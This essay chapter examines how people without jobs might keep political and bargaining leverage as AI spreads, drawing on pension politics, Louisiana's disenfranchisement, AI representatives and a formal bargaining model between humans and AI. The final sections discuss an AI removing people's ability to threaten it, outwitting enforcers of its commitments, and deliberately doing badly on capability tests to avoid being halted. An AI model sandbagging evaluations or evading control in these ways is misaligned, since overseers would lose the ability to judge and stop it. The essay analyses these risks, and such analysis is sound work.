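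In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed delaying a cost-of-living increase and cutting benefits for people who retired early. Someone who retired at 62 would have received 55 percent of a full pension instead of 80 percent, with only months to prepare. Older people wrote to Congress in large numbers. The Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against abrupt cuts, and the administration dropped the plan.

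Pensioners did not block every cut. In 1983, when Social Security was running out of money, Congress delayed the cost-of-living increase by six months and began to tax some benefits. It also raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67, but so slowly that only people born in 1960 or later, who were then 23 or younger, would have to wait until 67. Pensioners and people close to retirement kept most of what they expected, and much of the cost fell on people too young to be paying attention to Social Security.

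AI could have helped those younger people more than the pensioners. A program that translated the 1983 bill into "you will wait two more years for your full pension" would have shown a 20-year-old what was at stake. Using AI to write their letters to Congress would have helped less. Congress took the letters of 1981 seriously because the people who wrote them were likely to vote, and a letter that takes no effort is weak evidence that its sender will vote.

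### Why pensioners may be a special case

Other people who live on government payments have defended them much less successfully. In 1996 Congress abolished the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families, most of them headed by single mothers, who had the same right to vote as pensioners. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* reports that, in earlier research, universal programs generally created engaged voters, but only some programs restricted to the poor did. It also finds that Old Age Assistance, a 1930s program for the elderly poor, brought Republican pensioners to the polls and lost President Franklin Roosevelt votes in Republican-leaning counties. Government payments may therefore make people more politically active without making them grateful to the government.

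Pensioners also have allies among younger workers, who expect to retire one day and many of whom would have to support their parents if Social Security did not. Retirees paid into the program while they worked, which makes the pension seem earned. Most of the money comes from a tax on wages, so pensioners still depend on other people's labor. Their success shows what people without jobs can achieve when most other voters work, but it is much weaker evidence about a country where hardly anyone works.

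People who lose their jobs to AI may also feel differently about politics from people who retire. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Those who expected AI to damage their industry were more likely to see the political system as "rigged", especially if they valued their work for more than the pay. The survey was taken at one time, so it cannot show which belief came first. People who think the system is rigged might vote in anger or not vote at all, and only voting would give them anything like the pensioners' influence.

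### What voters can do about AI now

The legal paper *How to Count AIs* expects people to keep the vote and use it to regulate AI. It proposes that AI systems run registered companies owned by people. If those companies came to control much of the economy, voters could tax them and pay out the money as a basic income. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, or let a company grow only after it had built a record of trustworthy behavior.

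American voters already have some power over AI companies. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures concerning data centers and favored limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They passed five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, among other limits, and rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which voted down a review requirement for large developments.

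*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports concerns about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution and notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting these projects for years. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), said the results further complicated the industry's plans to expand.

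These votes give residents leverage that doesn't depend on anyone's labor. A company needs land and a permit, and a town can refuse both even if nobody in it has a job. Some measures also let residents bargain. Bonatesta describes one in Grove City, Ohio, where voters must now approve any development that covers more than 50 acres or needs a lot of electricity or water, so a developer has to offer them something worth approving.

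The leverage is still limited. Nine of the 40 results came from non-binding measures. A company that loses in one town can try the next, and a ban doesn't affect data centers already running elsewhere. States can also overrule their towns. Denton, Texas, voted to ban fracking in November 2014, and about six months later the state took away its power to ban it. Towns would have much more leverage if their whole state refused together.

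Voters also replaced many state legislators. Bonatesta reports that Democrats gained a net 262 seats and will control at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers. The result shows that voters can still remove lawmakers, though it is not a verdict on AI, because many issues influenced those races. Voters can also lose that power, as the history of Louisiana shows.

### Louisiana takes away the vote

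In 1888 Louisiana had 127,923 Black and 126,884 white registered voters. Black votes helped decide the 1892 and 1896 elections for governor in many parishes (counties). In *United States v. Louisiana*, the federal judge John Minor Wisdom (1963) wrote that any split among white Democrats threatened to give Black voters the balance of power. After the 1896 election the governor asked for a convention to write a new constitution. One of the convention's leaders said they were meeting "to establish the supremacy of the white race".

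The Fifteenth Amendment barred the state from denying anyone the vote because of race, so the convention used other tests. A man had to be able to read and write, or own property worth $300. A "grandfather clause" exempted men who could vote before 1867, as well as their sons and grandsons. Black men in Louisiana could not vote before that year. Voters also had to pay a poll tax.

| Date | Registered Black voters | Registered white voters |
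|---|---|---|
| January 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| 1898, after new registration laws | 12,902 | 74,133 |
| March 1900, under the new constitution | 5,320 | 125,437 |
| 1910 | 730 | |

About 94 percent of the fall in Black registration between 1897 and 1900 came before the new constitution, from ordinary laws that the legislature had just passed, according to figures in 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898*. People often credit the constitution with the whole decline because they compare only the 1897 and 1900 figures. The smaller electorate then approved the convention, which never submitted the constitution to the voters. Under the constitution, about 51,000 white men got back onto the rolls while Black registration fell further.

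Louisiana needed its Black workers throughout. EJI's *On this day May 12, 1898* gives the state's Black population as 650,804, nearly half the total, and they did much of the work on the sugar and cotton plantations. In November 1887, about 10,000 sugar workers, most of them Black, tried to use this leverage by striking during the harvest, when a delay could ruin the crop. The state sent in the militia, and white vigilantes killed at least 30 people in and around the town of Thibodaux. The survivors went back to work on the planters' terms, because the planters, who could not do without their labor, could use violence to stop them from withholding it.

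Black citizens were also capable of challenging the new rules. They sued repeatedly, but state and federal courts ruled against them. An AI tutor could have taught more people to read, but the local registrar decided who had passed the literacy test. A later version, the "understanding clause", let the registrar ask an applicant to interpret any passage of the state or federal constitution, and he could fail even a perfect answer. Keele, Cubbison and White (2021), in *Suppressing Black Votes*, found that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points in parishes that used the clause, while white registration hardly changed.

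### Formal and actual power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the South to explain how people can gain formal ("de jure") power, such as the vote, and still lose most political contests to a group with more actual ("de facto") power. After the Civil War, formerly enslaved men gained formal power, but the planters kept their land, education and ability to act together, and used these to rebuild a low-wage economy much like the one before the war.

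Acemoglu and Robinson, in *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence*, turn this into a simple model. A few landowners want to hold wages down, many workers want a competitive labor market, and the side with more power gets its way.

landowners' power = *φ* × total spending on lobbying, bribery and intimidation

workers' power = *ω* + *η*, if they have the vote

Here *φ* (phi) is how much power each dollar buys, *η* (eta) is the power the vote adds, and *ω* (omega) varies by chance, because workers sometimes manage to organize but usually do not. Each landowner keeps spending until another dollar would bring in less than a dollar of expected profit.

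Suppose the vote adds 20 units to the workers' power, and each dollar the landowners spend adds 2 units to theirs. The landowners respond by spending 10 dollars more, gaining 20 units themselves. Their chance of winning is then the same as before the workers could vote. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that this perfect offset is a special result. It also requires that the landowners can afford the extra spending.

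If an AI tool adds a fixed amount to what citizens can do, it works just like the vote in the model's equations, and a rich opponent can cancel it by spending more. If AI also makes lobbying or surveillance cheaper, *φ* rises and the opponent wins more often. These are inferences from the model, which does not cover AI. They suggest that citizens should care about their opponent's costs as well as their own abilities.

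The model gives more reason for optimism about automation. Landowners in it spend more on political power when they have more to gain from cheap labor, so their need for workers can be a reason to keep those workers powerless. The mechanization of cotton picking reduced that need and removed part of the motive for repression. Acemoglu and Robinson list it among the causes of the old system's collapse, along with Black migration to the North, the civil rights movement and federal intervention.

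That is a problem for the view that people are safest when others need their labor. But the owners of advanced AI could have a different motive for weakening the vote. Planters wanted cheap workers, while an AI company that needs no workers may still want low taxes and weak regulation. If voters could take a large share of its profits, it would have much to gain from making their votes count for less.

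### Why elites extended the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that European elites shared the vote, even if it threatened their own power, mainly because they feared revolution. Higher taxes on the rich could have calmed the poor for a while, but the elites could have cut those taxes once the danger passed. The vote gave the poor a lasting say over taxes, which made the promise of redistribution believable.

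Suppose the poor could win the equivalent of 5 a year by revolting. The elite can promise them 10 a year, but will pay only in years when a revolt is possible. If a revolt is possible one year in ten, the promise is worth an average of 1 a year, and the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If it is possible nine years in ten, the promise is worth 9 and they can accept it. (This ignores the greater value of money that comes sooner.) A well-organized population, which can threaten revolt more often, is therefore less likely to receive the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, with its strong socialist party, built a welfare state early instead of making its political system more democratic.

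*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) argues that part of the British elite gained from a wider vote. Politicians with few voters to please can buy the ones they need with jobs and favors. If 40 of 100 voters might change sides, a politician with £1,000 can give each of those 40 a favor worth £25 and the other 60 nothing. If the electorate grows to 1,000, with 400 who might change sides, the favors shrink to £2.50 each. A sewer that costs the same £1,000 and is worth £5 to each voter now wins more votes. The 60 original voters who used to get nothing would benefit from the sewer, so they have a reason to support extending the vote.

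Britain's cities badly needed sewers in the 1830s. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29 years, and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. As the vote expanded, local governments' share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase went to sewers, clean water and roads. But spending on poor relief fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. This fits poorly with the theory that the vote was a promise of redistribution, although taxes on the rich did rise later.

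The evidence from other countries favors fear of revolution as the reason for extending the vote. *Workers of the World, Unite!* measured the threat of revolution in European countries between 1820 and 1938 by revolutionary events in neighboring countries, and found strong support for this explanation. Both accounts can be partly right, as Lizzeri and Persico themselves say, and Acemoglu and Robinson accept that other motives also mattered, especially when women got the vote.

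Neither theory implies that people will keep the vote after wide automation. If a government could put down any revolt with machines, it would lose the old reason for making concessions. The other reason might last longer, since rich people would still breathe the same air and catch the same diseases as everyone else, but they might find ways to protect themselves without elections. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model assumes that nobody can take the vote back. They argue that excluding voters becomes harder once parties have formed, but in Louisiana the largest party was the one that excluded them.

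### What would protect the votes of people nobody needs

Courts can protect voters only if someone enforces their decisions. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), a case from Alabama, the US Supreme Court refused to order officials to register Black voters. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if the white population was determined to keep them from voting, a court order would achieve little. The Supreme Court struck down grandfather clauses in 1915, and Louisiana soon replaced its own with the understanding clause. A federal court ruled against that clause in 1963, in an opinion by Judge John Minor Wisdom.

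Large numbers of Black Louisianans regained the vote only after Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965 and federal officials went to places where local registrars had refused them. About 32 percent of the state's Black adults were registered before the law and about 59 percent two years later. The civil rights movement had forced national politicians to address the issue, and those politicians had a reason to act because Black migrants to northern cities had been voting there for decades. People who lost the vote everywhere at once would have no such allies elsewhere in the country.

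Elections also need officials who count honestly and accept the result. In January 2021 President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there. Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, refused. Automation threatens this protection most directly, because a ruler who can replace officials and soldiers depends on fewer people who might refuse. Software that applied published rules would have treated Black applicants better than Louisiana's registrars did, if someone other than the ruling party could check it. But a ruling party that controlled the software would not need to persuade an official like Raffensperger.

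The support of other voters may last longest, but it could be weakest in the middle of the transition. Suppose a fifth of adults have lost their work to AI and live on payments that the rest fund. The working majority could cut those payments, or make it harder for people without jobs to vote, through an ordinary election. Once four fifths have lost their work, either policy would hurt most of the electorate, and a government would probably have to rig or cancel elections to impose it.

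People who still have jobs therefore have a selfish reason to protect those who do not, much as workers protect pensions they expect to draw. Louisiana's white voters had a similar reason but mostly failed to act on it. According to Wisdom, the rules of 1898 also took the vote from 20,000 to 30,000 of them. AI forecasts could make the danger easier to see. A worker who learns that a machine will probably do her job in six years has a reason to defend the unemployed now, while the majority still includes people like her.

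## Giving every person an AI representative

A worker may learn from a forecast that a machine will do her job in six years. To act on it, she has to find other people in the same position, agree on a demand with them and press it on an employer or a government, which few people have time to do. An AI representative is an AI system that negotiates, monitors and argues for one person or group. It could do much of this work for her, and in the most ambitious version of the idea, everyone would have one.

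Jan Kulveit and colleagues recommend giving every person an AI representative as a partial remedy for gradual disempowerment. But Kulveit later argued that the problem would remain even if everyone had a loyal one.

### The case for representatives

The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that a polluter and a neighbor could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, because somebody has to find everyone affected, work out terms they will all accept and make sure that people keep to them. These expenses, which economists call transaction costs, often exceed what the deal is worth. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI agents could reduce them to almost nothing.

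In one of Krier's examples, the parent of a child with asthma has an agent that charges diesel trucks a fee for using the street. Each truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route. If a neighbor in labor needs to get to the hospital, everyone's agents waive their fees. In another example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name a single price for accepting the pollution. Krier calls this a "digital union".

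Whether the factory has to pay that price depends on the law. Suppose the pollution does $100 of harm a year to each of the 10,000 residents, or $1 million in total, and a filter would cost $600,000 a year. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter, because that is cheaper than compensating them. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents can pay for the filter themselves, at $60 each, and each be $40 better off.

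Without representatives they would probably never collect the money, so easier coordination helps them even when the law is against them. But the legal right is worth another $60 to each of them, and anyone who cannot spare $60 cannot get clean air without that right. Krier accepts that bargaining does not settle who should start with which rights. He gives the example of a poor farmer who needs cash now and accepts too low a price from a factory for the right to pollute.

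Joint offers also create an opportunity for holdouts. Krier imagines homeowners who privately tell a program the lowest payment they would accept from a developer and all receive the same amount if the deal goes through. He thinks this gives them no reason to exaggerate. But if every owner must agree, the common payment has to satisfy the most demanding one. Suppose 19 owners would accept $10,000 and one wants $30,000. The developer must pay all 20 owners $30,000, and the most demanding owner can raise everybody's payment by asking for $40,000. Krier's other safeguard, a tax on whatever price an owner claims, would do more to discourage exaggeration.

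Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, make a similar case about online platforms. Rich people already have lawyers, brokers and assistants to compare offers and challenge unfair charges, and AI agents could do this for everyone else. Agents could also read the standard terms that almost nobody reads, find other users with the same complaint and help them leave together. Many users now stay because moving is too much trouble, but platforms need their attention and money, so a believable threat to leave gives them leverage.

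Platforms can refuse to deal with agents. Pattison and colleagues write that many platforms forbid automated access in their terms of service, and some secretly block or slow down agents. They propose that people who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead, that platforms and agents should both be open about what they are doing, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm.

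American law now gives some support to people who use AI agents. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order that had barred the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from buying things on Amazon for its users. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove a violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The ruling is preliminary and covers only hacking laws, and platforms can still try to enforce a ban through their terms of service.

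### Kulveit's objections

The first objection in Kulveit's *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) is that companies and states will have representatives too. Individuals would gain a great deal if they alone had this technology, but Kulveit finds it strange to expect an AI loyal to you and none loyal to the AI companies or the US government.

This objection weakens the case for AI representatives but doesn't defeat it. A large company already has lawyers and analysts, so its first AI lawyer may add little, while a tenant who has never had a lawyer gains a lot from an AI lawyer. As with unions and employers, the objection is stronger when the two sides are negotiating new terms than when one has broken an existing rule.

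Kulveit's second objection is that companies can pay for more computing power than individuals can. Today a person in a dispute with a huge company faces other people, and can sometimes outsmart them. Once both sides rely on AI, the company can buy a much stronger model and run it for much longer, so Kulveit expects the person with the cheap model to lose. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices.

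Kulveit admits it is unclear how much such differences matter. His research group tried to study bargaining between AIs of unequal power but had to cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of funding. A company usually has the advantage in both skill and patience. Liang and Xu's later experiments suggest that a gap in either matters, but that a gap in patience matters more.

A reader who replied to Kulveit's post took the objection further, arguing that even if only individuals had AI advisers, and all the advisers were equally intelligent, the richest people could widen their lead over everyone else because they could afford strategies that require a lot of capital.

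The third objection is that a company's agents can share information and work toward one goal, while a million people's agents serve a million sets of goals. Among the tenants of one landlord, some want lower rent, others want repairs and a few are about to move out. Another reader answered that representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. That seems right, and Forethought, a research organization, also expects near-term AI to make it much easier for groups to coordinate and hold each other to account. But even if tenants coordinate better than before, they may still coordinate worse than their landlord's agents, which can offer some of them a private discount to drop out of the group.

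Kulveit also raises a problem that better bargaining would not solve. If AI systems increasingly shape the culture people grow up in, a representative could faithfully pursue what its user wants while other systems change those wants.

He concludes that AI representatives help a little and are worth building, but that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. Krier, who is far more optimistic about markets, also relies on the state to define property rights and run the courts. If a truck company refuses to pay the clean air fee, for example, a court has to be able to force it to pay.

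One reply to Kulveit proposes a more specific institution. The government would give every citizen an equally powerful AI, which the citizen could adjust to their own values, and these AIs would debate under fixed rules in a kind of giant parliament. The government would also ban the private competition in which wealthy or reckless people's AIs pull ahead. This answers the objection about computing power, since nobody could buy more influence in the parliament. But a government would have to set up the parliament, keep the AIs equal and obey the parliament's decisions.

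Kulveit's own solution has the same difficulty, because something would have to keep the state on its citizens' side once it no longer needed them. Krier concedes that nobody can enforce a deal against the state, and hopes that public records and automated audits would make breaking one politically damaging. The health officials in Udaipur had records of the nurses' absences and excused them anyway, so such audits would work only if voters or courts could punish the violations they revealed.

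Another reader asked why companies would do things that were catastrophic for their own shareholders. Perhaps they would not, but that would protect most people only if most people owned a significant share of the companies. The richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of household-held stock, so a company could serve its shareholders well and still have no reason to listen to anyone else.

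### Better terms, latent leverage and new leverage

An AI representative could improve a person's position in three ways, and losing leverage affects each differently. First, it could get better terms within an existing bargain, as the agents in Project Deal did. As in the worked bargaining example, that gain shrinks as the other side's outside option improves.

A representative could also help people act together, letting them use leverage they already have but can't exercise alone. Suppose a ride-hailing company has 100,000 drivers and loses $50 a day in profit for each one who stops work. The drivers want a raise that would cost the company $5 a day per driver, or $500,000 a day in total. On their own, only 2 percent of them manage to organize a stoppage, but with AI representatives, 60 percent do.

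| | Daily loss for each missing driver | 2% stop work | 60% stop work | All stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company depends on its drivers | $50 | $100,000 | $3 million | $5 million |
| Driverless cars can take nearly all the trips | $1 | $2,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |

While the company depends on its drivers, the representatives turn a stoppage from a nuisance into a serious threat. Each day of it costs the company as much as six days of the raise. Once driverless cars can take nearly all the trips, the representatives still multiply the loss by 30, but only to $60,000 a day. The company would then save money by refusing the raise, even if the drivers never came back. If every driver joined, the loss would be no greater than what 2 percent of them could cause before the driverless cars.

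Real losses are less regular than those in the table. When only a few drivers stop, the others pick up their passengers, so the first missing drivers may cost the company almost nothing. This makes coordination worth even more than in the table, as long as the company needs the drivers. But even with perfect coordination, the drivers cannot cause a larger loss than the company would suffer if all of them left.

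Reaching 60 percent would also be difficult. The company could pay a bonus to anyone who kept driving, and an agent acting only for its own driver might accept it. Representatives could help by making conditional pledges, in which each driver promises to stop only if 60,000 others do, so that nobody would have to strike alone. A driver might still take the bonus on the second day unless breaking the pledge carried a penalty, such as losing a deposit held by a third party.

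The law may forbid the pledge. In 1983, about 100 private lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within about two weeks, but in 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal price fixing. Employees may generally strike together, but antitrust law tends to treat independent contractors, including many ride-hailing drivers, as competing businesses. Even software that organized these drivers perfectly might only make an antitrust violation easier to prove.

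Some latent leverage does not depend on anyone's labor. The delivery company DoorDash required its couriers to arbitrate disputes one at a time and agreed to pay most of the fees, which was cheap as long as hardly anyone complained. Then more than 5,000 couriers filed claims at once, and the fees alone came to over $9 million. In February 2020, a federal judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate. AI representatives could make such claims almost effortless to file, and the claims would work even against a company that delivered everything by robot. However, in response to cases like this, many companies now require arbitrators to handle similar claims in batches.

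The third possible gain is new leverage, a power over the other side that people did not have before, as opposed to one they had but did not use. A representative cannot supply this just by being clever. For example, the residents near the factory could refuse its pollution only if the law gave them that right.

One reply to Kulveit's post suggests that fusion power, biotechnology and nanotechnology might one day let people live comfortably in space colonies, so anyone whom society had disempowered could leave. This would greatly improve their outside option in bargaining. But they would need land or a spaceship, energy and machines, and the current owners would have to sell or give these to them. They would have to acquire them while they still had something to offer in return. Being able to leave would also give them leverage over the people who stay only if those people would miss them.

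### Unequal representatives

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides the inequality that AI agents could create into three parts: whether people can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. The number matters because a company can set a thousand agents to work on a problem at once, each trying a different approach. This advantage is smaller when the agents are very similar, because they tend to produce the same answers. Agents could also reduce inequality by filling in forms and claiming benefits for people who now give up on the paperwork. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic agents but lasting inequality in the most valuable uses.

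Falling prices should help with basic access. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability has fallen about 13-fold a year, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. They warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and the cost of checking an agent's work may fall more slowly.

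Cheaper AI does not necessarily narrow the gap. Suppose a tenant spends $10 a month on her representative and her landlord, a large company, spends $100,000. After a 13-fold fall in prices, both can buy 13 times as much, and the landlord still has 10,000 times as much computing. The landlord can also use the newest models before they become cheap. But the tenant may not have to wait long, because prices fall fastest at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year by Roodman and Bye's estimate. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models.

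How much this gap matters depends on the task. If her lease contains an illegal clause, a cheap model that finds it is as good as an expensive one. For tasks like this, she only needs the minimum quality of AI representatives to rise. But in a lawsuit over an ambiguous clause, she can lose even with an excellent representative if the landlord's is better.

There may soon be enough computing power for everyone to have an AI representative of some kind. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on an efficient model. Shared equally among 8.3 billion people, that is about five and a half hours of an agent's time per person per day. With the most capable models, the same chips could do the work of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, or 6 to 29 minutes of work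 per person per day. That might be enough to handle an occasional dispute with a landlord. But nobody plans to share the chips equally, and companies will want most of that time for their own work.

People with little money may also depend more on their representative, because they have nobody else to ask. Sharp and colleagues note that this makes them more vulnerable if the service is poor or stops working. Krier expects competition to keep agents loyal, since users can switch to a better one. Competition can correct faults that users notice, but the people with weaker agents in Project Deal were about as satisfied as everyone else. An open model on a person's own computer would be hard for an AI company to withdraw during a dispute with that person, though it would probably be weaker.

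Krier suggests that governments give people vouchers for AI agents, much as they pay for public defenders. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", which would guarantee everyone a useful agent, even if others had better ones. Either policy could be cheap and do a lot of good, but the government would be paying for agents that people might want to use against it. American legal aid has had this problem. In 1996 Congress barred legal aid organizations that took federal money from bringing class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of many people. It also barred them from challenging welfare laws in court, until the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2001.

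## A formal model of lost leverage, and two proposals for new leverage

The other party in Mohseni's formal model, published in November 2026, is AI itself, rather than a company or a government run by people as in the disputes so far. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that people and AI will go on benefiting each other because each will need the other, even if the AI is far more capable and does not care about people. Mohseni uses the model to work out when this would happen. The model assumes only that AI systems behave as if they pursue goals, which may differ from people's, and it does not depend on what an AI feels.

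### The terms of the model

People and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. The result depends mainly on five quantities:

- The *share people need* is the share that would leave them as well off as they were before AI. Back then they had everything, but AI also makes resources more productive. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, people who get four times as much out of each unit need a quarter of the total, or 0.25.
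- *Independence* is the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without people. An AI with an independence of 0.9 would lose a tenth of its output, so its dependence is 0.1.
- The *cost people can impose* is what the AI would lose through conflict if bargaining failed, again as a fraction of its full output.
- *Bargaining power* covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. It does the same job as bargaining weight in the example of the worker and the firm.
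- *Care* is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to people's well-being compared with its own goal.

### How much leverage is enough?

Suppose an AI with all the resources and people's full cooperation would produce 100 units of whatever it is pursuing. Without people, it would produce 90. If it left people the quarter of the resources they need, it would produce 75. An AI that doesn't care about people would therefore rather do without them, unless a breakdown would reduce its output by more than another 15 units. To keep their quarter, people must be able to impose a loss greater than 0.15 of the full 100 units.

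Without care, people can stay as well off as before AI only if

AI's dependence + cost people can impose > share people need.

The table applies this to people who need 0.25.

| AI's independence | Cost people can impose | Most the AI would give up | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | No |

This condition does not depend on bargaining power. If the AI would give up at most 0.30, a good negotiator might get people 0.28 and a bad one only 0.15, but if it would give up at most 0.10, no negotiator can get them 0.25.

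Skill can still matter a great deal while the condition holds. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values, all with people unable to impose any penalty. A good enough deal was possible in 62.3 percent of them, but people got one without relying on the AI to care about them in only 36.8 percent. Mohseni attributes the difference to the AI's bargaining power. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

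Mohseni also traces one path on which the AI slowly becomes more independent. People become worse off than before AI when independence reaches about 0.34, because the AI's bargaining power has grown too, but a good enough deal remains possible until about 0.67. Between those points, AI representatives that bargained well could make a real difference.

The damage people can do is measured as a fraction of the AI's output, so a fixed amount of damage matters less as the AI becomes more productive. If people could destroy 20 units of output, the fraction would be 0.20 for an AI that produces 100 units and 0.02 for one that produces 1,000. An AI that shares resources only to avoid damage would also be better off without people, which gives it a reason to remove the threat.

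Once people have neither kind of leverage, only the AI's care for them protects them. If they need 0.25, an AI that gets 10 units of output from its resources must have a care level of at least 0.80, and one that gets 1,000 units needs about 0.997, because the more an AI can produce, the more of its goal it gives up by leaving people their share. The exact numbers depend on how one measures well-being. The required level approaches 1 only if the AI's goal is insatiable, meaning that it always values more resources, and Mohseni accepts that this could be false.

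Caring AI systems also have to compete with uncaring ones, and an AI that leaves people a quarter of its resources may grow more slowly than one that keeps everything. In the model, caring systems hold their place only if the expected penalty for uncaring systems is at least as large as the share that caring systems give up. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and take half of their resources, the expected penalty is 0.25, which is just enough. If monitors catch every uncaring system but take only a fifth of its resources, the expected penalty is 0.2, which is too small even with perfect detection.

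### Chokepoints

An AI's dependence on people helps only those it cannot replace with other people. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, each gets only its outside option, however badly the AI needs the input. Suppose the AI would pay 30 for a crew to maintain its power plants, and two towns could each send one. Each town's outside option, what it would have without a deal, is 5. If the first town asks for 20, the second can ask for 19, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price is 5.

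If the towns bargain together, they can ask for nearly 30. They create a chokepoint, an input that the buyer needs and cannot get from anyone else, just as unions do with labor.

The leverage belongs to whoever controls the chokepoint. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls the computing hardware that AI needs. This elite stays as well off as before, without any care from the AI, until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs a care level of 0.81 to stay as well off as before, even when independence is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose in a conflict. When Mohseni gave them the elite's values for both, they needed no care at an independence of 0.5.

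A chokepoint also gives buyers a reason to find a way around it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe Taiwan as the only source of high-end AI chips and urge other countries to subsidize their own factories. Those factories, if successful, would reduce Taiwan's leverage, much as robots could reduce the leverage of Hyundai's union.

### The commitment problem

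A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. This commitment problem can leave both sides worse off. Suppose people now get 60 and the AI gets 40. Further development would raise the total to 300, so the AI could give people 100 and keep 200. But by then it could also give them only 30, and they would be unable to stop it. If people expect this, they will halt development while they can, and both sides will miss out on the gains.

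If the AI could bind itself to pay the 100, people would let development continue. Mohseni warns that the AI may later outwit whoever enforces the promise, and that the terms of any such deal reflect each side's bargaining power when it is made. The best time to make a deal is therefore while people can still halt development.

The vote may have solved a similar problem between European elites and the poor. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism survives its crises, builds on that account and adds that such arrangements need continual political work to last. The dockworkers who made the 1960 agreement could win back a lapsed guarantee because they could still strike.

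People also have to know when to halt an AI, or the power to do so is of little use. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests, even if it cares about people. Suppose the AI gains 100 if it is allowed to continue and loses 10 by hiding its ability, whether or not it is caught. It is then better off hiding unless testers catch it more than 90 percent of the time. Better testing can therefore protect people's leverage.

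### Objections to the model

The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni discusses, argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better, because the supply of AI is limited. By the logic of comparative advantage, it makes economic sense to leave people the tasks where AI's lead is smallest. Suppose an hour of an AI system's time can produce either chip designs worth $1,000 or ten legal letters. Each letter costs $100 in lost design work, so it is worth paying a person up to $100 to write one. But if computing becomes so plentiful that another hour is worth only $1 elsewhere, a letter costs ten cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that.

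Mohseni accepts that people may always add something. But they must add more than the share they need, and other people must not be able to undercut them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly warns that people's comparative advantage may not pay enough to live on. Smith himself sees an exception if energy can be turned into computing, because using it for more AI could then pay better than using it to keep people alive.

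A more promising reply is that some essential tasks may always need people, or that new ones will keep appearing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares a future in which some essential tasks still need people with one in which AI can do them all. In the first, human work becomes the bottleneck, and in the long run people keep a substantial share of total income however good AI becomes. In the second, that share falls toward zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots. Mohseni agrees that AI's dependence on people need not end if new human tasks keep appearing. AI's eventual independence is an assumption of the argument, not a result of the model, and much of the disagreement is about whether that assumption is true.

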